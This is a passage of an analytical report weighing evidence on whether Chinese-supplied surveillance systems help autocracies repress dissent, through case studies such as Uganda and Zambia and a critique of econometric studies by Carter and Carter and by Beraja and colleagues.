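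Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese money influences these purchases. Beraja and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much Chinese aid a country received and how likely it was to buy Chinese surveillance AI (estimate 0.004, standard error 0.049), and the tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies stayed at 0.218. A measure limited to Chinese financing came closer to showing an effect (0.036, standard error 0.021). In the Huawei data, however, earlier Chinese aid predicts more projects.

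The contrast makes sense if financing matters most for expensive systems. Few poor governments can pay for a national network out of one year's budget, but many could afford a small camera system. The aid totals also don't show whether a loan paid for the surveillance equipment, since a country may have borrowed heavily for a railway and bought its cameras with cash.

The two accounts disagree much less if they answer different questions. Unrest and crime help explain why a government wants a surveillance system, while credit, price and friendly relations help explain why it can afford one and why it buys from a Chinese seller. The second question matters more to whether Chinese technology is a distinct threat, especially where a government can buy only on credit.

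Loans can also change who controls the equipment inside a country, even when Beijing has no political plan for it. Jili and Gagliardone both point out that Chinese official finance strengthens governments rather than private companies or civil groups. A private operator might resist a police request for its customers' data, at least for a while, but a state monopoly built with a state loan has less reason to do so.

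If credit is as important as the Philippine and Ethiopian deals suggest, sales of large systems to poor governments should fall when Chinese banks lend less. Chinese lending to African governments fell by 30% in 2019, partly because of concern about their debts. The years since then would be a good test, but the Huawei data end in 2017 and the trade data in 2021.

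## How buyers have used the technology against dissidents

A contract shows that a government bought a surveillance system, but not that its police have used it on an opponent. Evidence of political use can reach five levels:

1. Contract: the government agreed to buy the system.
2. Installed system: the equipment is in place.
3. Working capability: the system does what the seller promised, such as matching faces in a crowd.
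4. Political use: officials used it on a particular opponent or group of protesters.
5. Harm: that use helped bring about an arrest, a beating or some other injury to the target.

Harm is the hardest to establish, because the tool has to have made some difference.

Accounts of these cases also tend not to distinguish between phone spyware, camera recognition and help from engineers. Spyware reads messages on the phone, where they are not encrypted. A company's engineers can help buyers use spyware or cameras, even if another company made them.

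The table gives the highest level that the evidence supports in each case.

| Case | Tool | Chinese contribution | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2018 | Phone spyware | Huawei engineers, according to Ugandan officials | Harm (arrests), disputed |
| Uganda, 2020 | Street cameras | Huawei cameras | Harm (arrests), but no named example |
| Zambia, 2019 | Phone spyware and location tracking | Huawei engineers, according to Zambian officials and the ruling party | Harm (arrests), disputed |
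| Venezuela | Identity card and database | ZTE servers and software | Political use |
| Myanmar | Street cameras | Equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies | Working capability, as officials described it |
| Iran | Cameras and number plate recognition | Unclear | Harm (confiscated cars) |
| Kenya | Street cameras | Huawei cameras | Installed system |

### Bobi Wine's phone

In December 2018, Ugandan intelligence officers were listening to the phone calls of Bobi Wine, a pop star and member of parliament whose legal name is Robert Kyagulanyi. He seemed to be arranging for opposition politicians to speak at his concerts, but he used street slang that the officers couldn't follow. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019), a police commander passed on a presidential order to get into Wine's WhatsApp and Skype messages. A six-man team tried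 for days with spyware and failed. Ugandan officials said that Huawei technicians who worked in the same offices then got into the messages within two days.

In a WhatsApp group, the officers found a list of 11 lawmakers whom Wine planned to add to a concert programme. Hundreds of police went to his beach club, which was the venue, and arrested dozens of organisers and guests. Wine said the police had known about speakers he had not announced, which is the best reason to think the hack made a difference.

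The spyware apparently wasn't Chinese. It was modelled on Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group, and Uganda had received it in early 2017. Five Israeli government technicians trained the Ugandans, who learned to read emails and texts with it but not encrypted messages. Before that, Uganda had used FinFisher, from an Anglo-German company. Huawei's staff contributed their skills, and one official said the operation would have been impossible without them. Parkinson and colleagues found no evidence that anything particular to Huawei's network made the hack possible, or that the company's executives in China knew of it.

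Huawei said it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. A Ugandan presidential spokesperson called the report "totally false", according to OODA Loop. But a government spokesman had already confirmed to the reporters that Huawei technicians were working with the police and intelligence agencies. The reporters had also seen internal police documents that named the engineers, and screenshots of Wine's chats. This is unusually good evidence for a secret operation, although the officials were anonymous. The screenshots prove that somebody got into the group, but not that Huawei's staff did it.

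Later accounts have made the case less clear. An article republished by the Carnegie Endowment (2020) summarized reports from Uganda and Serbia as accounts of Huawei technicians helping to install facial recognition cameras. In Uganda's *Observer*, Kisakye relays a claim by Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan rights group, that the 2018 hack led to mass arrests before and after the 2021 election. The hack may well explain the arrests at the beach club, but another explanation fits the hundreds of arrests two years later much better.

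### Uganda's cameras and the arrests of 2020

President Yoweri Museveni's government in Uganda signed a $126 million contract with Huawei for a national camera system in May 2018. It paid $16.3 million upfront and borrowed $104 million from Standard Chartered, a British bank, so the sale did not depend on Chinese credit. When installation in the capital, Kampala, was about 85% complete, the police said they were already using facial recognition, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. Ingrid Turinawe, an opposition leader, called the cameras "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019).

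On 18 November 2020, police arrested Wine while he was campaigning for president, and protests broke out. Over two days, 54 people died, according to the country report *Uganda 2020*. Other counts exceed 70.

Yahoo's *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020) reports that police officials then confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them find some of the more than 836 suspects they had arrested. Museveni said the system had 83 monitoring centres and 522 operators. The police statement is the clearest admission in any of these cases that a Chinese camera system led to arrests after a political protest.

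The claim that cameras found "some" of the 836 people leaves open how many they found, which could be 20 or 600, and how. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) describes police scrutinising videos and detained protesters identifying their accomplices, neither of which requires recognition software. ugdailyeye's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020), which summarises an *Observer* article, makes the stronger claim that police tracked more than 1,000 people with facial recognition. It also cites an anonymous Huawei official who said the company had supplied the technology and had no part in the crackdown. That could be true even if the cameras led to hundreds of arrests, since trained police can run the system themselves.

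Some of those arrested may have been looters whom any police force would have looked for. Without a named person and a record of how the police found them, it is impossible to tell how much the cameras helped and how much the informers did.

### Zambia's bloggers

Zambia's case resembles the hack in Uganda more than the camera arrests. In April 2019, President Edgar Lungu's office ordered a crackdown on critical news sites, including one called Koswe, or "The Rat". Parkinson and colleagues, who interviewed Zambian security officials, report that Huawei staff got into the Facebook pages of Koswe's bloggers, found their phone numbers, and used another company's spyware to locate the phones. At a meeting in the presidential mansion, two technicians showed the phones' movements on maps that also marked Huawei's antennas. Over the next few days they kept in touch with the police, who arrested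 the bloggers near the town of Solwezi.

Zambia's ruling party posted on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked down and arrested four bloggers, according to The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019). A party spokesman told reporters that the telecommunications regulator worked with Huawei to find people who spread "fake news". The party had little reason to invent Huawei's role, though it might have exaggerated what the police could do.

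The government nevertheless called the investigation "malicious". Huawei denied any business with the regulator's cybercrime unit, although two officials said its employees made up about half of the unit's staff of 40. It also said it had never sold a safe city system in Zambia. The country has bought such technology, and Roberts puts the spending at more than $250 million. But ZTE built the main camera network in the capital, Lusaka, so Huawei's statement about safe cities could be accurate. That statement doesn't address the officials' account, which does not involve street cameras.

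*Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts et al., 2023) avoids this confusion by sorting purchases into five categories: internet interception, mobile interception, social media surveillance, safe city systems and biometric identification. A ban on exporting facial recognition cameras would not have protected the Zambian bloggers, because the tools used against them belong to the first three categories.

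### Venezuela's fatherland card

Venezuela's government uses the fatherland card, which ZTE helped build, mainly to distribute subsidised food, cash bonuses and other aid. Reuters reported in November 2018 that the card's database could also record whether someone had voted. President Nicolás Maduro had spoken of rewards for voters who scanned their cards during the May 2018 presidential election, and his supporters set up "red points" near polling stations for them to do so.

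The card therefore had a documented political use that put pressure on millions of people. A family that depends on subsidised food can worry about staying away from the red point without knowing exactly what the database records. Proving that a particular person lost food because of a database entry is harder, since local party organisers could also punish neighbours whose politics they already knew.

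ZTE's local head told Reuters that the company had sold servers for the database and was developing a payment application, but had no role in how the government collected or used the data. The government presents the card as a way to deliver social programmes efficiently. Both accounts could be true even if the government also used the card to put pressure on voters.

### Myanmar and Iran

Officials in Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, switched on 335 surveillance cameras in December 2020, under an elected government. A coup about seven weeks later put the military in control of the system. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2021 that the system could scan faces and number plates and alert the authorities to people on a wanted list. Huawei told the organisation that it had supplied standard equipment and that the recognition technology came from elsewhere.

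Reuters reported in July 2022 that the junta had since started new camera projects in at least five cities, using cameras from Huawei, Dahua and Hikvision. Both reports warned that the cameras could expose opponents of the coup, but neither traced an arrest to them. The wanted-list function is still dangerous, because soldiers who seize a government also take over its cameras and can change the names on the list.

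In Iran, there is better evidence of harm than of who supplied the system. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who appeared in public without a headscarf. Going without one had become a common form of protest since Mahsa Amini died in custody the previous September. By mid-June, according to police figures that Amnesty International cites, the police had sent almost a million warning texts to women seen in cars without a headscarf and had confiscated about 2,000 vehicles. They could do this with licence plate readers alone, without facial recognition. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that the authorities had also installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university.

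The Chinese company Tiandy has sold cameras to Iran's security forces, according to the research company IPVM. The US government restricted exports to Tiandy in December 2022, partly because of its dealings with the Revolutionary Guards. Neither fact shows that Tiandy's cameras produced the warnings. The Iranian government has been open about the surveillance itself, presumably because it wants women to know they are being watched.

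### Kenya's youth-led protests

Young Kenyans stormed parliament on 25 June 2024 during protests against a tax bill, and demonstrators have marked the anniversary since. A watchdog counted 127 people killed since 2024, according to The Citizen's *Kenya police turn out in force on protest anniversary* (2026).

Nairobi already had at least 1,800 cameras in a Huawei safe city system, but the best-documented methods at the 2026 anniversary protests were much older. Police sealed off the city centre with roadblocks on the main roads (allAfrica, *Bringing Guns and Tanks to a Knife Fight*, 2026). The interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, said that undercover detectives had been among the demonstrators (allAfrica, *Murkomen Defends Plain-Clothes Officers, Says DCI Operatives Monitored Protests From Within*, 2026). In July, the government was setting up groups of respected local figures to pass on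 information about security before the 2027 election (Africa Intelligence, *Ruto administration boosts local surveillance in run up to general election*, 2026).

Phone networks may matter more than cameras in Kenya. Police who find a protest organiser through a phone may not have used Huawei cameras at all. *Telecoms, Ubiquitous Surveillance and State Crime* (Shabibi, 2026) examines how closely Kenyan police work with mobile operators, covering both live tracing and records of past movements. Safaricom, the country's largest operator, has said it does not share customers' data without a court order.

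This could soon change. The day after the anniversary, Kamau (2026), in *Nairobi to Get Facial Recognition Cameras First*, reported Murkomen's plan for a facial recognition system in six cities, which would cost 25 billion Kenyan shillings and be linked to the national registration database. The link may matter more than the additional cameras, because it could let police identify protesters on whom they have no file. The system is still only planned, so the arrests and killings since 2024 can't be attributed to it.

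### The survey of 11 African countries

The broadest recent study is the Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (March 2026). Researchers from Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe wrote detailed reports on the surveillance of public spaces in their own countries, especially with facial recognition and number plate readers. Chinese companies had supplied all 11 countries, according to Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*.

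Total spending came to at least $2.1 billion, of which Nigeria, Mauritius and Kenya accounted for more than half. The real total is higher because, as IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* explains, the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine. Spending is also a poor guide to political danger. Mauritius spent $456 million on a population of under 1.3 million, or around $360 a person, while Nigeria spent $470 million, or about $2 a person, but this gap doesn't mean that dissidents are proportionally worse off in Mauritius.

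The study's central political finding is that governments often turn these systems on opponents, journalists and peaceful protesters, but the evidence varies a lot between countries. Wairagala Wakabi, one of the study's editors, says in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* that Uganda and Zimbabwe use the technology, including facial recognition, to suppress dissent. The Ugandan police's own statements support at least part of this claim. For Zimbabwe, the institute's press text says only that government critics fear the technology targets them. An earlier survey, Paradigm Initiative's *Smart Cities Safe Citizens Zimbabwe* (2024), also recorded that fear, which may well be justified but is not evidence of use.

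In Mozambique, researchers found cameras in places where the political opposition is concentrated. This could be deliberate targeting, but opposition voters in many countries live disproportionately in large towns, which also have the most traffic and theft. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of motive unless it holds among districts with similar crime rates.

The study is best read as a set of expert case reports. It can show that political use happens in some countries, but not how often, because local researchers only learn of cases that somebody noticed, and many others may be secret. According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, the Open Society Foundation funded the study. The foundation supports human rights campaigns, but the spending figures and the gaps in the law don't depend on who paid for the research.

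### Do the cameras reduce crime?

China's foreign ministry told Parkinson and colleagues that African countries had built safe cities to improve people's lives, and that describing these projects as surveillance "smacks of ulterior motives".

Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (Hillman and McCalpin, 2019), a review for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared this claim with Kenyan police statistics, which showed a smaller fall in 2015. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the system was installed.

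These figures are stronger evidence against the marketing than against the cameras. Reported crime can rise because people find it easier to call the police, or because officers record more of the reports they receive. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to policing, and might have risen further without the system. Measuring the cameras' effect would require comparing the areas that got them with similar areas that did not.

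The newer African study does not fill this gap. It found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced crime or terrorism in any of the 11 countries, but it did not show that they had failed. Almost no independent evaluations exist, and governments that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a system without ever testing it deserve some suspicion.

Research on ordinary security cameras gives a rough idea of how much these systems might reduce crime. Piza, Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras relative to comparison areas. The effect was clearest in car parks and was not significant for violent crime. Most of the studies come from rich countries, with older cameras and police who can respond to what the cameras show. Opposition leaders in Uganda said their police were too corrupt and overburdened to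 use the footage against criminals.

Some benefit is therefore plausible, and residents may value it. Respondents in the Zimbabwean survey listed crime prevention among the advantages of smart cities, along with better traffic and water management. But even a large fall in theft would not rule out political use, since the same system can serve both purposes.

### Measured and asserted chilling effects

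A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear surveillance. It could be the largest harm, since it can affect people the police never arrest, and even people who were never recorded because the camera was broken.

Most statements about whether surveillance deters protest in these countries are assertions. Tony Roberts, who edited the African study with Wakabi, says that unregulated surveillance inhibits peaceful protest. Wakabi says activists are less willing to attend protests because they fear later arrest. In Uganda, Unwanted Witness makes the same argument in a report, according to Sunrise, which also mentions a man named Mugume whom Apple had warned about possible spyware. These accounts come from people who know many activists, and the mechanism is plausible. But none of them shows how many people stayed at home, or whether they did so for fear of cameras,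 spyware or being shot.

Researchers can measure a chilling effect when they have a record of behaviour before and after people learn of surveillance. In a 2016 study, Jonathon Penney examined visits to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles. Visits fell sharply after Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, revealed mass internet surveillance in June 2013. This chilling effect concerned private reading, so it is weak evidence of whether a Kenyan student would join a march past a camera.

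The effect of surveillance is harder to judge from attendance at protests. Nairobi's centre was almost empty on 25 June 2026, but the police had closed the roads, so the low turnout is not clear evidence of fear. After the hack, Bobi Wine switched between several phones and borrowed others from sympathetic strangers, but he kept trying to hold rallies. Surveillance evidently made his work harder, and someone less famous and less determined might have given up.

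Kenya's plan could allow a better test because Nairobi is due to get facial recognition before the other five cities. Researchers could survey people in all six cities before the first cameras start working and again afterwards, asking whether they had attended a protest or decided against one, and why. If attendance fell more in Nairobi than in the cities still waiting, and Nairobi residents gave the cameras as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence than anything available from Kampala or Harare. The researchers would have to start soon and would need a way to protect the answers from the police.

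## Whether the technology increases repression

Suppose an autocrat decides in January to stop the opposition from winning the next election. By December the government has bought a Chinese surveillance system, passed a law against "false news", hired 500 internet police and arrested twice as many bloggers as the year before. The arrests might have doubled even without the surveillance system, because the decision in January led to both the purchase and the arrests.

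Autocracies are more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, when repression would probably rise anyway, so comparing buyers with non-buyers can overstate the harm. The comparison can also understate the harm, because effective surveillance could make a country look less repressive. If police find the organisers of a march before it starts, they can stop it without using violence against a crowd.

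Researchers cannot run an experiment that assigns surveillance systems to autocracies at random, so they have to estimate what the buyers would have done without the equipment.

### Building a comparison for each recipient

Carter and Carter made the most thorough attempt to test whether the technology increases repression. They applied a method called generalized synthetic control to data on 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017, worth roughly $1.6 billion in total.

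Suppose that for years the level of internet filtering in one autocracy stayed halfway between the levels in two others. The first country then receives a Huawei project and the other two do not. Afterwards, its filtering level rises by 0.5, while the midpoint of the other two rises by 0.1. The project's estimated effect is the difference, 0.4.

With dozens of countries, a statistical model does the matching:

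*Y* = *β* × *treated* + *δ* × *X* + *λ* × *f* + error.

*Y* is a country's level of repression in a given year. *Treated* switches from 0 to 1 when the country receives a project above a chosen value, and stays at 1. The controls, *X*, include protests, coup attempts, presidential elections, income and access to electricity. The *f* terms stand for pressures that reach many countries at once, such as the spread of smartphones, and *λ* is how strongly each country responds to them. Nobody observes these pressures directly, so researchers infer them from repression levels that move together across countries.

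Carter and Carter first estimated *f* and *δ*, mainly from countries without Huawei projects. They then found the *λ* that best reproduced each recipient's record before its project, which had to cover at least five years, and projected that record forward as if the project had never happened. The estimated effect is the gap between the projected and actual levels, averaged over countries and years. They analysed autocracies and democracies separately, so autocracies are compared only with other autocracies.

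The repression levels come from V-Dem's country experts, who judge how often a government blocks political websites and shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for a political post. Higher numbers mean more repression.

### Huawei projects in autocracies and democracies

The table gives the estimates for projects worth at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets.

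| Outcome | Effect in autocracies | Share of the gap between autocracies and democracies | Effect in democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 19% | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | 26% | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 21% | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for political content | 0.207 (0.077) | 9% | −0.180 (0.176) |

The shares use the average levels in 2000, from Carter and Carter's *Online Appendix* (2024). For filtering, autocracies averaged 0.70 and democracies −1.41, a gap of 2.11, and 0.399 is 19% of that gap. Carter and Carter report similar shares of 20% to 25% for the first three outcomes and about 10% for arrests. On filtering, the average autocracy in their data is close to Uganda in 2021 and the average democracy is close to Canada or France, so a Huawei project is associated with a move of about a fifth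 of the distance from Canada to Uganda.

All four estimates for autocracies are clearly above zero. The effects take a year or two to appear, as one would expect if engineers had to install the equipment first. They then hold steady or grow. Ten years after the first project, the increase in shutdowns is about 35% of the gap.

The contrast between autocracies and democracies is convincing for filtering and shutdowns, but not for monitoring. None of the estimates for democracies in the table is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for monitoring runs from −0.06 to 0.47, which includes the estimate for autocracies. Lowering the cutoff for democracies from 0.42 to 0.33 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy adds more flawed regimes to the group and raises its estimated effect on monitoring to 0.394 (standard error 0.188), almost the same as in autocracies.

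Courts may matter more than the label. In a further analysis of democracies only, Carter and Carter let the effect vary with the strength of institutions. Their coefficients put the effect on monitoring at about

1.426 − 1.780 × *R*,

where *R* is V-Dem's rule of law index, from 0 to 1. A democracy scoring 0.5 would see a rise of 0.54, and one scoring 0.9 a small fall. Strong civil society and a free press went with similar protection. Carter and Carter call these results preliminary, but they fit the case of Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects. The president there quietly set up a unit in 2018 that compiled confidential personal data from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and the president disbanded the unit.

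### Testing the Huawei estimates

Synthetic control works well for a country that was already becoming more repressive, because the projection continues the trend. It cannot account for a decision the ruler made at about the time of the purchase, as in the imaginary autocracy above. Uganda passed a law in 2010 that let the government monitor private communications, and laws in 2011 and 2022 that made it easier to prosecute online speech, with sentences of up to ten years. If arrests rise in a country that changes its laws and its equipment within a few years, the estimated effect of the equipment will include any effect of the laws.

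A placebo test hides a few years before each project and checks whether the method finds an effect in them. It finds no significant effect, which is reassuring, but noisy data could also produce that result. A stricter equivalence test assumes that there was a sizeable difference before the project, and a low p-value would mean that the data can rule it out. The p-values range from 0.16 to 0.33. The appendix presents these high values as a success, but they mean that the data could not rule out a sizeable earlier difference.

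An expert who reads that Huawei is building a country's network might assume that monitoring has increased and score the country accordingly. Carter and Carter reasoned that such bias should also make other Chinese involvement appear to raise repression, and they report no evidence that it does. But their appendix shows that, in autocracies, large amounts of Chinese official finance were associated with more monitoring (0.309, standard error 0.132) and more arrests (0.186, standard error 0.077), and development aid was associated with more shutdowns (0.179, standard error 0.090). The first two estimates are not far from those for Huawei. Some of that finance may have paid for Huawei networks, which would explain the similarity without any bias among the experts. Even so, the check does little to support the results for monitoring and arrests. It gives more support to the results for filtering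 and shutdowns, where the Huawei estimates are roughly twice those for other Chinese money.

Carter and Carter also replaced V-Dem's data with Freedom House's internet freedom scores for 2011 to 2023. After a project of at least $1 million, autocracies' scores fell by about 3.2 points out of 100 (standard error 1.4). Access got worse and violations of users' rights increased. But the score for limits on content, which covers blocked websites, did not get worse, and this fits badly with the main result on filtering. The sample is only about a quarter as large as the one from V-Dem, and the scores, like V-Dem's, are analysts' judgements rather than counts of blocked sites.

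Another common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in each recipient with the change elsewhere. This method lowers the estimates for autocracies to 0.262 for filtering, 0.283 for shutdowns and 0.133 for arrests, all still significant. The estimate for monitoring falls almost to zero, at 0.041 (standard error 0.064). Carter and Carter have good reasons to prefer synthetic control, but monitoring is the weakest of the four results in several respects.

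Secret contracts could also bias the estimates, in either direction. A government with a secret Huawei contract is counted in the comparison group, which then looks more repressive than it should. Carter and Carter therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound, which would be right if the known projects were typical. But some governments advertise their systems, as Cameroon did when it announced its contract on a newspaper's front page. If those governments are also the keenest to use the technology, the known projects overstate its usual effect.

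The study's biggest limitation for the debate about AI is that all four outcomes it measures concern the internet, so none would change if police used cameras to identify people at a march. The projects are mostly communications networks, and the records are not detailed enough to distinguish a safe city system from ordinary network equipment. The records also stop in 2017, before Geedge existed and before most exports of facial recognition.

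The small size of many projects is another reason to doubt that they increase repression. The median project was worth $1.2 million, slightly more than the surveillance equipment promised to Kampala in 2014. The platform that President Museveni formally received the next year had 20 cameras at ten places in the city, which could hardly increase website blocking across Uganda. If filtering rises after a purchase like that, the purchase is more likely a sign of what the government was planning than the cause of the increase.

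On the other hand, the estimated effects on filtering and shutdowns are larger for larger projects. The estimate for filtering rises from 0.279 for projects of at least $250,000 to 0.481 for those of at least $10 million. The estimate for arrests does not follow this pattern, and the differences between project sizes are within the margin of error.

### Huawei, its rivals and the growth of the internet

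When more people are online, a government has more to censor, whoever built the network. To check whether this could explain their results, Carter and Carter repeated the analysis with countries that had above-median internet use, broadband subscriptions or telephone lines. None of these was associated with a significant rise in repression, and they concluded that Huawei's effect is distinctive.

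The check is fairly convincing for internet use. Its estimated effect on filtering in autocracies is −0.007, and even the top of the confidence interval, about 0.20, is half the Huawei estimate. The broadband result is not very informative because the standard errors are so large. For monitoring, the broadband estimate is −0.494 with a standard error of 0.694.

But a finding that the internet in general does not raise repression leaves open whether another company's equipment would. The study includes no contracts with Huawei's rivals, so it cannot show that autocracies that bought networks from Ericsson, Nokia or even ZTE became less repressive than those that bought from Huawei.

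The comparison group partly accounts for other sellers, because those autocracies must have bought their networks from somebody and could have bought filters too. If the recipients would have behaved like the comparison group without Huawei, then 0.399 is already the harm that remains after some governments switch to another seller, which is the (1 − *p*) × *E* that matters for a distinct threat. But a government that wanted a filter enough to buy one from Huawei would probably have searched harder for a substitute than a government that never bought one. In that case, the estimate of what Huawei added is too high. To find out, researchers would need a list of rival companies' contracts as complete as the one for Huawei, and would have to run the same analysis on both.

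### Surveillance AI and declining elections

Beraja and colleagues, whose trade data do cover facial recognition, built an index of how elections were conducted from questions such as whether the government harassed the opposition, whether the media were biased, whether civilians died in election violence and whether monitors could attend. They then compared each country's change in the index between 2005–2007 and the end of the 2010s with the number of Chinese surveillance AI deals it made in years of high unrest.

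Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in such deals was associated with a fall of 0.556 in the index (standard error 0.209), which is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the index across these countries. The estimate hardly changes after adjusting for total AI imports, unrest, trade and the size of the economy.

The economists suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's move towards tighter control, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. Their estimate for American technology is consistent with this. Deals with American companies during unrest were associated with a fall of 0.671, with a standard error of 0.360. That estimate is noisier, and its confidence interval just includes zero, but the comparison gives no evidence that elections deteriorated more in countries that bought from China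 than in those that bought from the United States. Either both countries' products do similar damage, or buying surveillance equipment in a year of unrest is a warning sign regardless of the seller.

The Chinese result is also less solid when broken down. For "smart city" deals alone, the decline is 0.206 with a standard error of 0.240, so it could easily be chance. By category, the sharpest fall is in whether elections are peaceful. That category counts riots and protests after the vote, so it overlaps with the unrest used to select the deals. The category for fair elections, which includes whether opposition leaders may run, shows no decline in the version without controls.

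A second analysis is more persuasive because it compares each country with itself over time. Elections got worse in the years after a country bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but not after purchases in calmer years. This could be because the technology does harm mainly when a threatened government uses it, or because threatened governments do harm anyway and happen to buy the technology.

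The economists also found that 1 of the 21 countries that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during high unrest became a consolidated democracy (about 5%), compared with 5 of the 23 countries below the median (22%).

The fourfold difference rests on only six democratizing countries. If those six were scattered among the 44 at random, a split at least this unlikely would occur about 19% of the time (p ≈ 0.19), according to Fisher's exact test, which is designed for counts this small. That is far above the usual 5% threshold. If just one of the five had stayed an autocracy, p would be about 0.35. The data are compatible with a large effect of surveillance on democratization and also with no effect.

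### Facial recognition and protest inside China

The best evidence that police cameras can suppress dissent comes from China itself. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with Chinese government procurement records, in which they identified 28,023 contracts between police or other security bodies and facial recognition companies.

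Unrest drove purchases of facial recognition in China. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit below the province) rose by one standard deviation, the local security agencies' facial recognition contracts rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Cause and effect are therefore as hard to separate in China as abroad, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest.

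The economists used the weather to separate the technology's effect from the unrest that may have led police to buy it. People are more likely to protest in some kinds of weather than in others, and the police do not control the weather. Suppose that a certain kind of weather normally brings four extra protests to a prefecture, but only two where the police have already bought a lot of facial recognition. The police may have bought it because the prefecture was restless, but that alone would not explain why the same weather leads to fewer extra protests there.

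The study found roughly this. Weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect where security agencies had acquired more facial recognition by the previous quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce the effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern places. A history of unrest did not reduce the effect by itself either.

News reports are an imperfect source of data on protests in a country with censorship, and journalists might be more cautious in places with more surveillance. The economists compared their counts with others, including Radio Free Asia's, and found similar levels. They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also measured a different outcome from the one in the Huawei study. Fewer protests may mean that more people are in prison, or that people stay at home because they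 expect the police to recognise them.

The Huawei data show no clear effect on protests. After projects of at least $1 million, the estimated change in protests in autocracies is −0.939 with a standard error of 0.993, which is too imprecise to establish or rule out an effect.

Chinese police also had data, cameras and skilled staff to use with the software. One municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. After unrest, agencies also bought high-resolution cameras, and those that acquired more facial recognition hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. An autocrat who imports the same software may lack both the data and the staff.

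### Equipment that buyers cannot operate

Steven Feldstein's 2021 book *The Rise of Digital Repression* documents several governments that imported tools of repression and then had difficulty using them. Carter and Carter, who cite the book, suggest that this difficulty is why Huawei sometimes lends its own staff, as in the Ugandan and Zambian hacking cases.

Other autocracies lack both skilled operators and China's control over internet companies. The political scientist Jennifer Pan found that Chinese censorship depends heavily on the government's power to make domestic internet companies delete content. In most autocracies people use Western social media, and the companies that run it usually refuse such requests.

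Researchers have found Huawei equipment capable of deep packet inspection in 72 countries, and evidence of its use for censorship in at least 18 of them. Many of the other governments may not want to censor, and some censorship will have gone unnoticed. But whether a country has the equipment is a poor guide to how much its government uses it.

Shutdowns have the largest estimate in autocracies, and it holds under both main methods, while the estimate for monitoring nearly disappears when the method changes. This could also be because shutdowns take less skill than surveillance, or because the experts find monitoring harder to see.

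If a lack of skills limits what recipients can do with the technology, the averages hide large differences between countries. If half the recipients never get their systems to work, an average effect of 0.4 would mean no effect in those countries and 0.8 in the rest. A modest system that comes with good engineers might then be the most dangerous sale. Carter and Carter could not test this because the records do not show which projects included engineers.

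## Whether other suppliers would fill the gap

Many governments that buy Chinese surveillance equipment also buy from other countries. Uganda attacked Bobi Wine's phone with spyware modelled on an Israeli product, and Pakistan intercepts calls with German and Emirati technology. If sellers like these would also take over the Chinese contracts, removing China would change only who supplies the equipment, and *p* in the formula (1 − *p*) × *E* would be close to 1.

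Deal counts support this objection. In Beraja and colleagues' data, autocracies and weak democracies made almost two thirds of their surveillance AI deals with companies from neither China nor the United States. American companies also sell to these buyers, though they do not favour them. The market is also worth competing for. Roberts et al. estimated in 2023 that African governments alone spend over $1 billion a year on digital surveillance.

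But a company that sells phone spyware can't necessarily build a police command centre, so *p* differs from one type of tool to another.

### Sellers by type of tool

Steven Feldstein's 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, the first well-known count of suppliers, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 of those countries, with Huawei alone supplying at least 50. American companies supplied 32, and Japan's NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, supplied 14. Since the index counted 75 countries in total, at least 20 must have had both Chinese and American suppliers.

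The index is now seven years old, and it counts each country once, regardless of how much it bought. The Associated Press's later figure of at least 150 countries with Chinese suppliers covers all kinds of surveillance technology, so the difference between that figure and the index's 63 does not measure growth.

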